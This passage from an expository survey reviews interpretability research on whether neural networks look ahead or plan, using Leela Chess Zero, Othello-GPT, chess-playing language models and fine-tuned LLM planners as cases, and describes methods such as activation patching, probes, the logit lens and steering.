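Researchers trained the Sokoban networks in order to study them, whereas Leela Chess Zero, usually called Leela, was built to win at chess. It is the strongest chess engine based on a neural network. In a tournament, Leela searches a tree of possible continuations, guided by its network. The network's policy head gives a probability for every legal move, and its value head estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss.

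Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the policy network without the search. Used this way, the network takes one board as input and outputs move probabilities after a single pass through its 15 layers, so any look-ahead has to happen within that pass. A bot that used only the policy head still reached ratings above 2600 on the chess site Lichess, far better than most amateurs but clearly below the best human players.

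The network is a transformer, like most language models, but it processes the 64 squares of the board instead of tokens. Attention lets every square draw on information from every other. To score a move, the policy head combines only two of the final hidden states, those of the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on, called the target square. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network would also store information about later moves on the squares those moves involve, which gave them specific squares to examine in each position.

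Leela's training doesn't settle whether the network looks ahead. Its developers trained it to reproduce the results of tree searches guided by an earlier network. It could do this by working through the likely replies itself, or by learning which features of a position tend to go with which results. For example, a knight that attacks two pieces at once is often well placed, and a network can recognise this pattern without representing any later move.

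### Puzzles that a weaker network fails

In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. Jenner and colleagues count each of these as one move, though chess players would call them half-moves, so the third move is White's next turn. They wanted to know whether the network already represents the rook's move to h4 when it moves the knight to g6.

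The researchers began with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with one winning line, and used a much smaller chess network (390,000 parameters, against Leela's 109 million) to remove the easy ones. They kept a puzzle only if the small network gave each of the player's winning moves a probability of at most 10% and Leela gave each at least 50%. The small network also had to give the opponent's reply at least 50%, which makes the line close to forced. About 22,500 puzzles remained.

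The filter removes puzzles that a simple heuristic can solve, since the small network would probably have learned that heuristic too, but it leaves in puzzles that can be solved by heuristics too complex for 390,000 parameters. It also selects positions where look-ahead is unusually likely, so the results can show that the network sometimes looks ahead but not how often it does so in a normal game. The filter favours sacrifices as well. In 83% of the selected puzzles, the opponent's reply is to the same square as the first move, as when the pawn takes the knight, compared with 47% before filtering. The effects described below are generally much weaker in the other 17%.

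### Changing one square at a time

To apply activation patching to a chess network, a researcher runs the network on a puzzle and on a slightly altered ("corrupted") version of it. The researcher then copies the hidden state of one square at one layer from the altered run into the original run. If the probability of the winning move falls, the state it replaced held information that the network needed and that differed between the two boards.

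Patching detects only differences between the original and altered boards, so the choice of altered board determines what the experiment can find. If the altered board came from another game, almost every square would hold different information, and patching almost any of them would do damage. If the alteration were crude, such as an enemy pawn guarding g6, the knight move would become bad for an obvious reason, and the experiment would mostly show how the network handles such reasons.

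Jenner and colleagues therefore used the small network a second time. For each puzzle, they generated a few hundred boards by adding a pawn, removing a pawn or moving one other piece. They kept those on which Leela's probability for the original winning move dropped below 10% while the small network's assessment of that move hardly worsened. They also discarded boards that had become much better for the player, because there a new move might simply be stronger. Of the remaining boards, they took the one that changed the small network's move probabilities least. The alteration thus spoils the winning move for a reason that affects Leela's choice but barely affects the small network's. (Leela normally also reads the preceding positions of the game. The researchers fine-tuned it to do without them, so they didn't have to invent a history for each altered board.)

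The researchers measured damage in log odds, which are ln(p / (1 − p)) for a move with probability p. When they patched the target square of the third move in layer 10, the log odds of the winning move fell by 1.88 on average. A drop of that size would take a move from 50% to about 13%, or from 90% to about 58%.

For comparison, they took the largest effect in each puzzle among the 61 squares other than the altered square and the targets of the first and third moves. These maxima averaged 0.55, enough to lower a move's probability from 50% to about 37%. The altered square and the first move's target also had large effects, which is unsurprising because the altered square holds most of the difference between the boards in the early layers, and the first move's target feeds directly into that move's score in the late layers. The third move's target matters in the middle layers. In the knight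 puzzle, the strongest effect shifts from the altered square, h6, to the third move's target, h4, and then to the first move's target, g6.

The network's choice of move evidently depends on something stored on h4, but this experiment can't show what. It only disrupts the winning move and doesn't change it to another specific move. Perhaps h4 matters because it is a weak point in the current position, and the network never represents a rook moving there. Jenner and colleagues were also unsure why the squares of the opponent's reply matter so little. They suggest that the reply may be too obvious in these puzzles, or that suppressing the opponent's best reply doesn't make the first move look worse.

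### The path from the later move to the earlier one

If the third move influences the first, attention has to carry information between their target squares. Each layer has 24 attention heads, and each head computes 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights that set how much information each square takes from every square. Jenner and colleagues patched the output of all 360 heads, one at a time, and found that L12H12 (head 12 in layer 12) had a much larger average effect than any other. In 29.8% of the puzzles, its largest weight was the one that carries information from the third move's target square to the first move's.

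They then set that single weight to zero. In more than 10% of the puzzles, the log odds of the winning move fell by more than 1.5, enough to lower a move's probability from 50% to 18%. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much smaller effect. It is striking that one weight can matter this much, even in a minority of puzzles, because the network computes about 1.5 million of them for each board. But in puzzles where the opponent replies on a different square from the first move, the other 4,095 weights matter more. L12H12 may have another function in those positions.

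Other heads seem to compute what the third move would achieve. Jenner and colleagues found 78 heads whose attention follows the way a knight, a bishop or a rook moves. If the third move would put a rook on h4, a "rook head" could compute which squares the rook would attack from there. To test this, they took the heads for the piece that makes the third move and blocked the information flowing out of that move's target square. They left the connection to the square the piece moves from intact, so that the network could still represent the move itself. In 60% of the puzzles whose winning line continues beyond the third move, the log odds fell by at least 1.5. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or blocking a random square, had little effect.

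This partly answers the worry that h4 matters only as a weak point in the current position. If that were so, the network should not depend so heavily on the heads for the one type of piece that will arrive there. The experiment also comes closest to the evaluation that Bush and colleagues require of a planner, because it concerns the consequences of a foreseen move.

### Reading off the third move

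A probe can test more directly whether the hidden states specify the third move. Jenner and colleagues gave theirs the form of an attention weight. Given the first move's target square t, the probe assigns every square y a score as the possible target of the third move:

score(y) = (U h_y) · (V h_t) + c

Here h_y and h_t are the hidden states of the two squares, and the probe learns the matrices U and V and the constant c. A second probe of the same form then predicts where the piece comes from.

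After layer 12, the probe identified the target square of the third move in 92% of held-out puzzles. On a copy of the network with random weights, the same kind of probe was right in 15%, so most of the first probe's accuracy depends on what the network learned in training. The Sokoban probes lacked this control. The score could reach 92% only because the filter kept puzzles that Leela solves and that have a nearly forced line. In most positions, the third move depends on an opponent's reply that can't be determined in advance.

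By the definition used here, the network therefore plans in many of these puzzles. Jenner and colleagues claim only that it looks ahead along a single line of moves. They did not test whether it searches by comparing several lines.

### Longer lines and second candidates

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the experiments to the fifth and seventh moves, the player's third and fourth turns. Patching the fifth move's target had a noticeable effect in most types of puzzle. For the seventh move, the effect was small, and a probe did only slightly better than on a network with random weights. The evidence that the network processes positions as far as seven moves ahead is therefore rather weak, and Cruz describes the seventh move as near the limit of its look-ahead.

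The results depend heavily on which moves in the line land on the same square, and Cruz labels each puzzle by this pattern. In a 112 puzzle, such as the knight sacrifice, the first two moves land on one square and the third on another, while in a 123 puzzle all three land on different squares. A later move by the player had the strongest effect when the two moves before it shared a square, as they do when the opponent captures a sacrificed piece. It had the weakest effect when it landed where the opponent had just moved. For instance, the fifth move matters a great deal in 11223 puzzles but hardly at all in 11233 puzzles.

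The same ordering held for the third and fifth moves and, less clearly, for the seventh. L12H12 mostly followed this pattern too, and in some five-move puzzles it carried information directly from the fifth move's target to the first move's target. The network therefore seems to reuse one mechanism at several distances rather than a separate memorised rule for each.

No single mechanism covers all puzzles. Head L12H12 matters more when the line ends in checkmate, and head L12H17 matters more when it doesn't. The network doesn't depend strongly on any one head to solve three-move puzzles of the 123 type. It may divide look-ahead among several specialised parts, or it may use a large stock of tactical patterns. Cruz acknowledges that the experiments can't distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

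Probes also recovered the opponent's moves with high accuracy, but patching the squares of those moves had no significant direct effect. The network may hold this information without using it, or its use may be too spread out for patching one square to detect.

To test whether the network considers more than one line, Cruz looked for positions in which Leela gave each of two first moves a probability of at least 30%. Each first move also had to lead to a reply and a third move that the network predicted with high confidence, and the two first moves and two third moves had to have four different target squares. About 600 of more than four million puzzles qualified. When Cruz patched the third move's target square in one line, the probability of the other line's first move often rose.

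So the network seems to represent and use both lines. It is less clear whether it compares them. Move probabilities must add up to 1, so anything that lowers one candidate's score raises the probability of the others, even if the network scores each candidate on its own. L12H12 did carry information along the two lines separately. Separate scores might still meet the requirement of evaluation, as long as each reflects where its line leads. But the effects were modest, and Cruz reports them for groups of only 36 to 111 puzzles each.

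### Right moves that disappear

Jenner and colleagues kept only puzzles that Leela solves, because they needed to know which line it might be foreseeing. Their results therefore don't cover cases where the network foresees one line but chooses a different move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) found such cases in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* by reading out the network's preferred move after every layer.

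Their method is the logit lens, which a writer called nostalgebraist introduced for language models in 2020. It passes the hidden states of an intermediate layer directly to the output head, skipping the remaining layers. In a language model, this means rescaling one position's hidden state and multiplying it by the unembedding matrix. In Leela, the policy head instead takes the hidden states of all 64 squares together as input.

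Leela needs an adjustment, because it rescales its hidden states after every step. Each layer consists of an attention step and a feed-forward step, which processes every square separately. Either step has the form

h' = norm(a·h + f(h)),

where f is what the step contributes, a is a constant and norm is the rescaling. To read out a layer, Sandmann and colleagues set f to zero in all later steps but kept the rescaling, apart from the constants it adds. This puts the hidden states into roughly the form that the policy head expects. Unlike a probe, the lens has no trained parts that could learn to solve the puzzle. But it can misread a layer that stores its information in some other form.

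As a check, Sandmann and colleagues used the readings from different layers to choose moves in games against one another. The ratings rose from 351 for the input to 1082 at layer 10, 1670 at layer 13 (the second to last, since numbering starts at 0) and 2268 for the whole network. The readings therefore produce sensible chess moves, but those from a middle layer are at the level of a weak amateur.

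In many puzzles, the right move ranked first at some intermediate layer but not in the final output. Sandmann and colleagues call these forgotten puzzles. Using nearly the same filters as Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648 of them, compared with 23,601 puzzles that the network solved. They also required that Leela find the player's later moves once the right first moves were on the board. In one forgotten puzzle, the winning move sacrifices a rook on g4. The lens gives this move a probability of 88% at layer 10 and 61% at layer 13, but the final output gives it 12% and a safer rook move 40%. Of the forgotten solutions, 87.3% involve a sacrifice, and in 68.3% of cases the network replaces the solution with a quiet move.

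Sandmann and colleagues repeated the three experiments on these positions to test whether look-ahead fails in them, and it seems to operate more or less normally. Patching produced the same pattern as in solved puzzles, with somewhat smaller effects. Cutting the key weight in L12H12 again lowered the log odds of the right move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of cases. Probes found the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. Part of that gap may come from the puzzles themselves, because probes on a random network also did worse on these positions.

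### Did look-ahead find the right move?

An intermediate layer could also arrive at the right move by luck. In one example that Sandmann and colleagues trace, the early layers favour greedy captures and later ones favour checks. Most of the forgotten solutions are captures (77.9%), checks (76.9%) or both. In another example, the winning move is a queen capture that already has a probability of 63% after the first layer, well before the layers in which look-ahead seems to operate. The network presumably favoured the move because it was a capture, without having foreseen the checkmate that follows.

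Sandmann and colleagues tested how often the right move depends on look-ahead. They took 2,068 forgotten puzzles in which patching indicated look-ahead and the right move still ranked first at layer 13. They then cut the weight that carries information from the third move's target to the first move's target, and read out layer 13 again. They also cut the corresponding weight in a second head, L13H3, which partly backs up the first.

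| Weights set to zero | Right move no longer leads at layer 13 |
|---|---|
| Look-ahead weight in L12H12 | 29.9% |
| All other 4,095 weights in L12H12 | 9.8% |
| Strongest other weight in L12H12 | 5.8% |
| Look-ahead weights in L12H12 and L13H3 | 44.4% |
| Strongest other weight in each of the two heads | 7.5% |

The margin over the controls is good evidence that look-ahead made the right move the network's top choice in a considerable share of these puzzles. But in more than half of them, the right move was still the top choice after both cuts. Other paths may carry the same information, so the rates are lower bounds on how often the network relied on look-ahead. Even so, the rates don't justify saying that the network had worked out the solution in all 8,648 puzzles.

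### Are cautious preferences to blame?

Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the network had learned a general preference for safe play, which is usually sensible but wrong in these puzzles. To measure this preference, they used hand-written formulas from Stockfish 8, an older chess engine, that score features such as king safety and threats. They calculated how much each legal move would change a feature, then averaged these changes, weighting each move by the probability it had at a given layer. On positions from ordinary computer games, the late layers increasingly favored moves that protected the player's own king and reduced the opponent's threats.

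They then steered against this preference. For each feature and layer, they computed the direction v in the hidden states that most increases the network's preference for the feature, and changed every square's hidden state to

h' = h + α·m·v,

where v has length 1, m is the average length of a hidden state at that layer and α sets the strength. The best setting, chosen on a separate set of 10,000 general puzzles, acted at layer 13 with α = −0.5 and made the network care less about reducing the opponent's threats. It recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On the general set, steering raised the share of solved puzzles from 88.6% to 92.4% when the researchers chose the strength on one half and tested it on the other, and random directions did much less.

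Sandmann and colleagues infer from this that late preferences for safety override a solution the network has already computed. The 71.7% alone is weak evidence that the network had already computed the solution, because the same steering also solved 34.4% of the general puzzles for which no layer had shown the solution. Steering solved 519 general puzzles that the network had previously failed and lost 129 that it had previously solved. The published percentages imply that roughly 280 of the 519 were forgotten puzzles and roughly 240 were puzzles for which no layer had shown the solution. Steering evidently makes bold moves more likely whether or not the lens had found them before, and bold moves are usually right in puzzles.

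Sandmann and colleagues considered a version of this objection. In 98.3% of the forgotten puzzles, the solution starts with a capture, a check or a sacrifice, so the steering directions might just favour such moves regardless of risk. They measured how well each Stockfish feature picks out these types of move and found that features that do so better also tend to work better for steering (correlation 0.45 for recovering forgotten puzzles). All four safety features worked better than this relationship predicts, though the safety of the player's own king did so only slightly. Move types therefore seem to explain only part of the effect.

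The timing of the change is better evidence for an override. In 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles, the right move still leads after the last attention step, so the final feed-forward step must displace it, and that step can't bring in new information from other squares. When Sandmann and colleagues steered at layer 2 instead, they recovered some of the forgotten puzzles. The intermediate readings for these puzzles stayed close to normal, and about three quarters of the right move's gain appeared only in the final layer. So in these puzzles, steering mainly weakened whatever the final layer does to the right move and did little to strengthen the earlier layers' solution.

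They also tested whether training had taught the network to prefer the safe move. They reran the type of search that produced Leela's training data on each forgotten puzzle, and on average 93.1% of its visits went to the correct move. Training on these positions would therefore have rewarded the correct move. This rules out a misguided objective, and it is consistent with a preference that works well in ordinary games but leads to mistakes in rare ones.

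Even so, "override" may suggest more harm than the figures support. Any process that revises its answer will sometimes discard a right one, and forgotten puzzles are by definition the cases where that happened. In the layer 13 reading, the right move ranks first in 43.7% of the forgotten puzzles but in only 76.7% of the solved ones. Stopping there would gain about 3,800 puzzles that the full network misses and lose about 5,500 that it solves. The final layer therefore improves the network's play overall, although some of its corrections are mistakes.

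A more direct test of the inference would steer the network while also cutting the look-ahead weights. If steering uncovers a solution that look-ahead had computed, many of the recovered moves should disappear again. If steering only makes the network more likely to play risky moves, most of them should stay.

The value head gives a further reason for caution. In 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, it rates the position after the right move above the position after the move the network chose, but in that comparison it evaluates positions in which the move has already been played. On the puzzle position itself, it gives an average win probability of only 21.6%, compared with 75.6% after the right move. Sandmann and colleagues attribute the low figure to the value head predicting the result of the network's own play, including its mistakes. This is plausible, since the network's move probabilities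 imply almost the same number (23.0%), but it means the value head provides no independent sign that the network had seen the win in advance. With tree search switched on, Leela can evaluate the position after the sacrifice directly, and it finds the right move in 53.7% of the forgotten puzzles with a budget of eight positions and in 99.1% with 2,048.

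## What changes when the task is open text instead of a board game

Jenner and colleagues knew where to look for a foreseen move in Leela because each puzzle's winning line gave them the square. Open text rarely offers this kind of help. In one task from *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* (Dong, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a language model receives the first sentence of a story, such as one about a big car named Dependable, and adds a sentence that introduces an animal. In the paper's example, the animal is a chatty parrot. A researcher who wants to know whether the model already represented the parrot when it wrote its first word has much less information about where to look than in a game.

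| A board game gives | The story task gives | Error that can follow |
|---|---|---|
| A fully known state | A few facts in the prompt, with the rest left open | Mistaking traces of the prompt for something the model computed |
| A short list of legal actions | A huge vocabulary and many wordings for one idea | Missing a plan because the probe looks for one exact word |
| Concept labels from later play | Labels from the model's own answer, for whatever concept the researcher thought of | Announcing a plan that anyone could guess from the prompt |
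| A best line, computed by an engine | Many acceptable continuations | Taking a change of wording for the loss of a plan |
| A hidden state for each square | No particular position for the animal | Testing the wrong position, or so many that one succeeds by chance |
| A clear score | Judgments of quality | Mistaking damaged text for a changed plan |

### Labels that are too exact or too easy

In open text, the obvious counterpart of a future move is a future token. As a comparison for their work on verse, Ma and Rui trained linear probes on general text to predict the token k positions ahead. Accuracy fell steadily as k grew, and at eight tokens it was indistinguishable, in all three of their models, from a baseline that uses only how common each token is. This is good evidence against a general store of upcoming tokens, but weak evidence about whether the models represent upcoming content.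 A model's activations may encode that a parrot will be mentioned before they encode whether the phrase will be "a chatty parrot" or "a parrot who loved to chat". The position of "parrot" is then not fixed, so a probe for the eighth token will often miss it.

Dong and colleagues avoid this problem by probing for properties of the whole answer. Their probes use the hidden states at the end of the prompt to predict, for example, which of four animals will appear, how long the answer will be, or which option the model will choose after explaining its reasoning. The classification probes scored well above a random baseline. Dong and colleagues conclude that models plan at least part of their answer as soon as they have read the prompt.

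A random baseline is easy to beat. One of Dong and colleagues' multiple-choice questions asks where Sammy might go if he wants to be where the people are, and one option is "populated areas". A classifier given only the text of such questions could probably learn to predict many of the answers. A probe should therefore beat a text-only classifier of similar capacity to show that the model has computed something in advance, much as the Sokoban probes had to beat probes on the raw board. Dong and colleagues found that probes trained on one dataset still beat the baseline on another, so the probes hadn't just learned one dataset's quirks, but a shortcut from question to answer could also carry over.

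Dong and colleagues also asked the models to estimate the length of their answers in advance. The base models' estimates had almost no correlation with the actual lengths, while the probes predicted them much better. Length is evidently hard to guess from the prompt without training. But the probes were trained on many measured answers, and a text-only classifier with the same training might also do well. Dong and colleagues leave open whether any of these representations influences the answer, so under the definition used here, the representations are candidates for plans.

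Open text also makes interventions harder to score. In the chess puzzles, a drop in the probability of the winning move clearly indicated damage, because only one line won. If a researcher patches a hidden state in the story task and the probability of "parrot" falls, the model may have lost its plan, or the probability may have shifted to "macaw". The researcher has to decide beforehand which continuations count as the same plan, and the task provides no rule for this.

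### A board that the network never saw

In some cases between board games and open text, a language model reads and writes sequences about a world whose facts a researcher can list. The best-known example is Othello-GPT, a small transformer that Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained on transcripts of Othello games (*Emergent World Representations*, 2022). In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board and flip any opposing discs they enclose in a line. The network received only the squares in order of play, each as one token, without the board or the rules.

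Li and colleagues trained the main version of Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves, and its top prediction was illegal in only 0.01% of cases. They trained another version without any games that opened on C5, one of the four possible first moves. Its error rate was still only 0.02%, so memorised games can't explain the performance.

Li and colleagues could probe a single Othello-GPT hidden state for the contents of every square, even though the model has one hidden state per move and none per square, because a simple program can compute the true board from the moves. Linear probes for "black", "white" and "empty" were wrong on at least 20% of squares, not much better than on an untrained network. Nonlinear probes, which have an extra layer, reduced the error to 1.7%, compared with about 26% on the untrained network.

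*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still raises the possibility that the nonlinear probe, not the network, had computed the board state. The comparison with the untrained network is partial evidence against this, and an intervention provides stronger evidence. Li and colleagues adjusted the hidden states until the probe's output showed that one disc had changed, then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The adjustment reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. The method worked equally well for boards that no legal game could produce.

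A year later, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that the linear probes had failed because they tested for the wrong concept. The network represents a disc as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, so the representation of a black disc changes with every move. To recover the colour, a probe would have to reverse its answer on every other move, which a linear probe can't do. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" were right on up to 99.6% of squares, compared with 75.0% for linear probes for colour. Adding the new probe vectors to the hidden states changed the network's predictions as reliably as the earlier, more elaborate edits.

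Nanda and colleagues take this as a warning against "projecting our preconceptions" onto a network. Othello offers few plausible ways to describe a disc, yet researchers still needed a second study to find the one the network used. When a linear probe fails on open text, the researcher may have no complete description of the state to derive a better concept from.

They also found that from the middle of the game onwards, the network often had the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than it had the complete board. Editing its representation of the board still changed its predictions in these positions. The network therefore seems to have more than one way of finding legal moves, so a representation that passes an intervention test may be only one of several sources of the output.

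### A chess model that represents the players

In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) moved from random games to human ones. The Othello methods had worked poorly on a network trained on human games, and Karvonen suspected that about 130,000 games were too few. Karvonen therefore trained two language models on 16 million chess games from Lichess, with each character of the game notation as a token. The larger model, with 50 million parameters, made legal moves 99.8% of the time and scored 64% against the weakest setting of the engine Stockfish 16.

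Linear probes identified the contents of 99.6% of squares, compared with 74.7% on an untrained network. Karvonen then edited the hidden states, but not the transcript, to delete a piece that the model was about to move. The share of moves that were legal on the board without that piece rose from 40.5% to 92.0%.

Another of Karvonen's probes detects player skill, and skill also varies among writers of open text. The transcripts don't include the players' ratings, but the probe could tell players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy (69.3% on an untrained network). In games that started with 20 random moves, adding a skill vector raised the larger model's score from 16.7% to 43.2%. Presumably the random moves looked like the work of weak players, and the model continued in the same style. Karvonen could also check that at least 98% of the steered model's moves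 were still legal, but open text has no equivalent test for whether steering has simply damaged the model.

The representation of skill helps predict the rest of the game and influences the moves, but it isn't a plan, because it doesn't represent any later move. Open text has many properties like skill, such as the author's education or the intended reader. A probe for one of them may predict something about the rest of an answer, and steering along the probe's direction may change the answer. The probes that predict response length could be using such a property. For example, a hidden state might represent that the question calls for a detailed answer without representing any of the answer's content.

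### Language models trained to write formal plans

Researchers often call what these networks have learned a "world model", which *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) describes as a representation or mapping of a world. In *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*, Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026) looked for world models in a much larger network, the pretrained language model gemma2-9b-instruct. They fine-tuned it to write complete plans in two domains commonly used to test planning programs. In Blocksworld, an arm moves blocks one at a time to build a given stack. In Logistics, an airplane carries packages between locations.

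The model works in text, but in a formal notation that lets the researchers list everything. A state consists of predicates that are true or false, such as (on block1 block2), and each action has preconditions. For example, the arm can pick up a block only if the arm is empty and nothing is on top of the block.

Emami and colleagues fine-tuned models on three kinds of plans: random walks through valid actions, random walks that never return to an earlier state, and near-optimal plans from a planning program. The models reached the goal in 97% to 100% of new problems of the same size. The researchers then cut each plan off at a random step, appended every possible next action in turn, valid or not, and recorded the hidden states over that action's tokens.

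From the middle layers on, linear probes separated valid from invalid actions almost perfectly. Probes for the state were less consistent. They detected perfectly whether the arm was empty but were poor at identifying which block was on which. Emami and colleagues suggest that the balance of the labels may explain this, since the arm is empty about half the time, while a given block is rarely on top of another given block. Running the same probes on the original model would show how much of this the fine-tuning added.

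They also checked whether the model's output probabilities ranked every valid next action above every invalid one, and they tested the models on Blocksworld problems with more blocks than the three to five in training. The table shows the results in percent, for models that wrote only actions and no intermediate states:

| Training plans | Valid actions ranked first, Blocksworld | Valid actions ranked first, Logistics | Goal reached, 6 blocks | Only valid actions, 6 blocks | Goal reached, 10 blocks |
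|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random walks | 80 | 82 | 0 | 72 | 0 |
| Random walks without returns | 36 | 33 | 53 | 53 | 0 |
| Near-optimal plans | 9 | 4 | 59 | 64 | 6 |

Emami and colleagues treat the ranking as a measure of how far the model has recovered the rules of its world, but a low score doesn't necessarily mean that a planner is flawed. The model trained on near-optimal plans gives almost all the probability to its next action and almost none to the others, valid or not, and the order of those others has little to do with its plan.

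The model trained on plain random walks showed the opposite pattern. It had the best rankings on familiar problems, and it wrote only valid actions in 72% of the six-block problems, but it solved none of them. This may be partly because the random walks in its training had only two to five actions. The validity probes remained accurate on the larger problems for all three kinds of training.

### Why a recovered state is not a recovered plan

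Unlike a state, which describes the present, a plan concerns what happens later. The difference is clearest in Othello-GPT, which was trained on games of random moves. Preparing a later move could not have improved its predictions, yet Nanda and colleagues recovered the board state from the model almost perfectly. The validity probes of Emami and colleagues also concern the present, because they judge an action already in the text. Emami and colleagues note that they did not test whether the representations they found influence the model's output.

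*From Next Token Prediction to (STRIPS) World Models* (2025) notes that planning requires a model of how states change as well as a description of the current state, and that the state representations found in transformers have not proved good enough to support planning. Even a network that had both might choose each action by a learned rule instead of making a plan.

For a further test, a researcher would have to find a later step in the hidden states and change it while keeping the current state and the goal fixed. In Logistics, for example, three packages might be waiting beside the airplane, all bound for the same destination. The shortest plans load all three, fly them there and unload them, and the loading order doesn't matter. Suppose a probe at the end of the prompt is better than a text-only classifier at predicting which package the model will load third. The researcher could then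 steer the hidden state towards "package 1 is third".

If the model uses this representation as a plan, it should load the other two packages first and package 1 last. If the vector only makes package 1 less likely as the next action, package 1 should come second about as often as third. Probes for the current state should give the same readings as before, and random vectors of the same length should not have this effect. These results would show that a later step shapes the earlier ones. The stricter criterion of Bush and colleagues also requires problems in which some orders fail, so that the researcher can test whether the model forms a bad plan and then replaces it.

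### Do the game results transfer?

Linear probes and added vectors transfer fairly well. Both worked on convolutional networks that play Sokoban and on language models that read game transcripts, and linear probes also worked on a pretrained model with nine billion parameters. Othello-GPT shows that these methods can work on a network that doesn't have a hidden state for every square.

It is less clear whether the findings from board games transfer to open text. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that they can. The researchers trained language models of the same design on different tasks, compressed the hidden states into a small set of codes, and measured mutual information, or how much knowing one code reduces uncertainty about another. For sentences from an artificial grammar, the information that the prompt's hidden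 states shared with the model's later decisions fell to about a fifth within ten tokens. When the task was to find a short path through a graph, the prompt's hidden states shared more information with the second intermediate node than with the first.

In the path-finding models, the hidden states also contained 7.6 times as much information about a correct path that the model did not take as about a decoy path when the paths were short, and 1.45 times as much when they were longer. This resembles the parallel and partly backward search in the Sokoban network, but mutual information can't show that the model used any of this information. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues also found no consistent difference between models trained to predict one token at a time and models trained to predict several, while the task mattered much more.

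The main reason to doubt that findings from board games carry over to text is the difference in training. The Sokoban network and Leela both had training signals that depended on events many moves later, whereas text prediction rewards look-ahead only where it helps to predict what people wrote. Othello-GPT shows how much training data can matter even within one game and one architecture. In the version trained on random games, a predicted move depended almost entirely on the discs that made it legal, while many other discs also mattered in a version that Li and colleagues trained on championship games. Reasoning models may be closer to the Sokoban network than other text models are, since their developers also train them with rewards for correct answers.

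The Sokoban network uses kernels to extend a route square by square across a grid. A language model has no such grid, so the same mechanism is unlikely to reappear there in the same form.

Nainani and colleagues call the game results "task-specific and horizon-bound". "Task-specific" seems right, but "horizon-bound" doesn't fit the Sokoban work well, because the labels there cover the rest of the episode. Karvonen cautions more broadly that chess has well-defined rules and lacks the ambiguity of natural language.

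The game results therefore make it plausible that a language model will learn to look ahead where its training rewards this, but only tests on text can show how often ordinary text rewards looking ahead. Rhyming verse is a convenient place to start because the rhyme limits the acceptable words at a known position to a fairly short list, much as a game limits the available moves.

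## Finding concepts without a list made in advance

A probe learns from labelled examples, so a researcher has to choose a concept before training the probe. This worked in Sokoban, but the first linear probes on Othello-GPT failed because they tested for the wrong concept. A reasoning model preparing an answer in open-ended text may use concepts that nobody has thought to label.

Several methods extract a direction, a feature or a written description from the hidden states before anyone decides what it stands for. They can find concepts that a researcher would never have listed. But a person or another language model supplies the name, and the wrong name can make an ordinary feature look like a plan.

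### Human concepts in a network that never saw human games

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. Leela began as an open-source re-implementation of AlphaZero and combines a network with a tree search in the same way. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) tested whether AlphaZero's network had formed human chess concepts anyway.

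They did start from a list. Conventional chess engines already compute many human concepts, from the presence of a passed pawn (one that no enemy pawn can stop) to the mobility of the pieces and the overall evaluation of a position. For a concept with value c and a hidden state z, a sparse linear probe typically finds the weights w and the constant b that minimise

average of (w · z + b − c)² + λ‖w‖₁

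The L1 norm, ‖w‖₁, is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. This term pushes most weights to exactly zero, and λ sets how strongly it does so.

McGrath and colleagues trained such probes at every block of the network and at many points during its training. Their "what-when-where plots" show what concept the network represents, when in training it appears and where in the network. Many concepts were easier to predict from the hidden states than from the raw input, so the network had computed something relevant to them. Many also appeared at about the same early point in training, when the network's choice of moves was changing rapidly. A second training run developed in much the same way. When the researchers used sets of human concepts to predict the network's evaluation, material (the pieces each side has left) mattered most early in training, while king safety and mobility became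 important only later.

King safety and mobility describe the current position, so none of this yet concerns a plan. McGrath and colleagues also stress that their probes measure correlation, not causation. The human concepts reconstructed only part of AlphaZero's knowledge, which suggests that the network represents things that were not on the list.

They looked for these using non-negative matrix factorisation. Suppose a matrix Z holds a layer's hidden states for one board, with a row for each square, a column for each channel, and no negative entries. The method approximates Z as a product ΩF of two smaller non-negative matrices. Each row of F is a pattern across channels, and the matching column of Ω gives the strength of that pattern on each square, which a researcher can draw on the board. Some of the factors related to the choice of move. A researcher still has to interpret the drawing,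 because a factor that is strong on the square where a piece is about to land might represent the coming move, or it might mark any square that several pieces attack. Reducing the factor there and checking whether the model gives that move a lower probability would help to distinguish the two.

### Contrasting a chosen line with a rejected one

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, point out that the earlier study of AlphaZero considered neither its search nor sequences of moves. They wanted to find knowledge that AlphaZero has and human players lack. They define a concept as a unit of knowledge, meaning that it is useful for some task and contains nothing irrelevant, and a plan as a deliberate sequence of actions that optimises for one or more concepts. The concept is the reason for the moves, so a researcher might be able to use a vector that represents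 it to learn what AlphaZero is optimising for, even though the vector doesn't specify any moves.

AlphaZero's search provides the examples. In any position, the search examines several lines and prefers one. Let z⁺₁, z⁺₂ and so on be the hidden states at some layer along the preferred line, and z⁻₁, z⁻₂ and so on those along a rejected line. Schut and colleagues look for the vector v with the smallest L1 norm that scores the preferred line at least as high at every step t:

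minimise ‖v‖₁ such that v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every t

A working version needs a positive margin between the two sides, because otherwise a vector of zeros would be the smallest solution. The concept such a vector represents is called dynamic because it holds over a sequence of states, while a static concept can be found in a single state.

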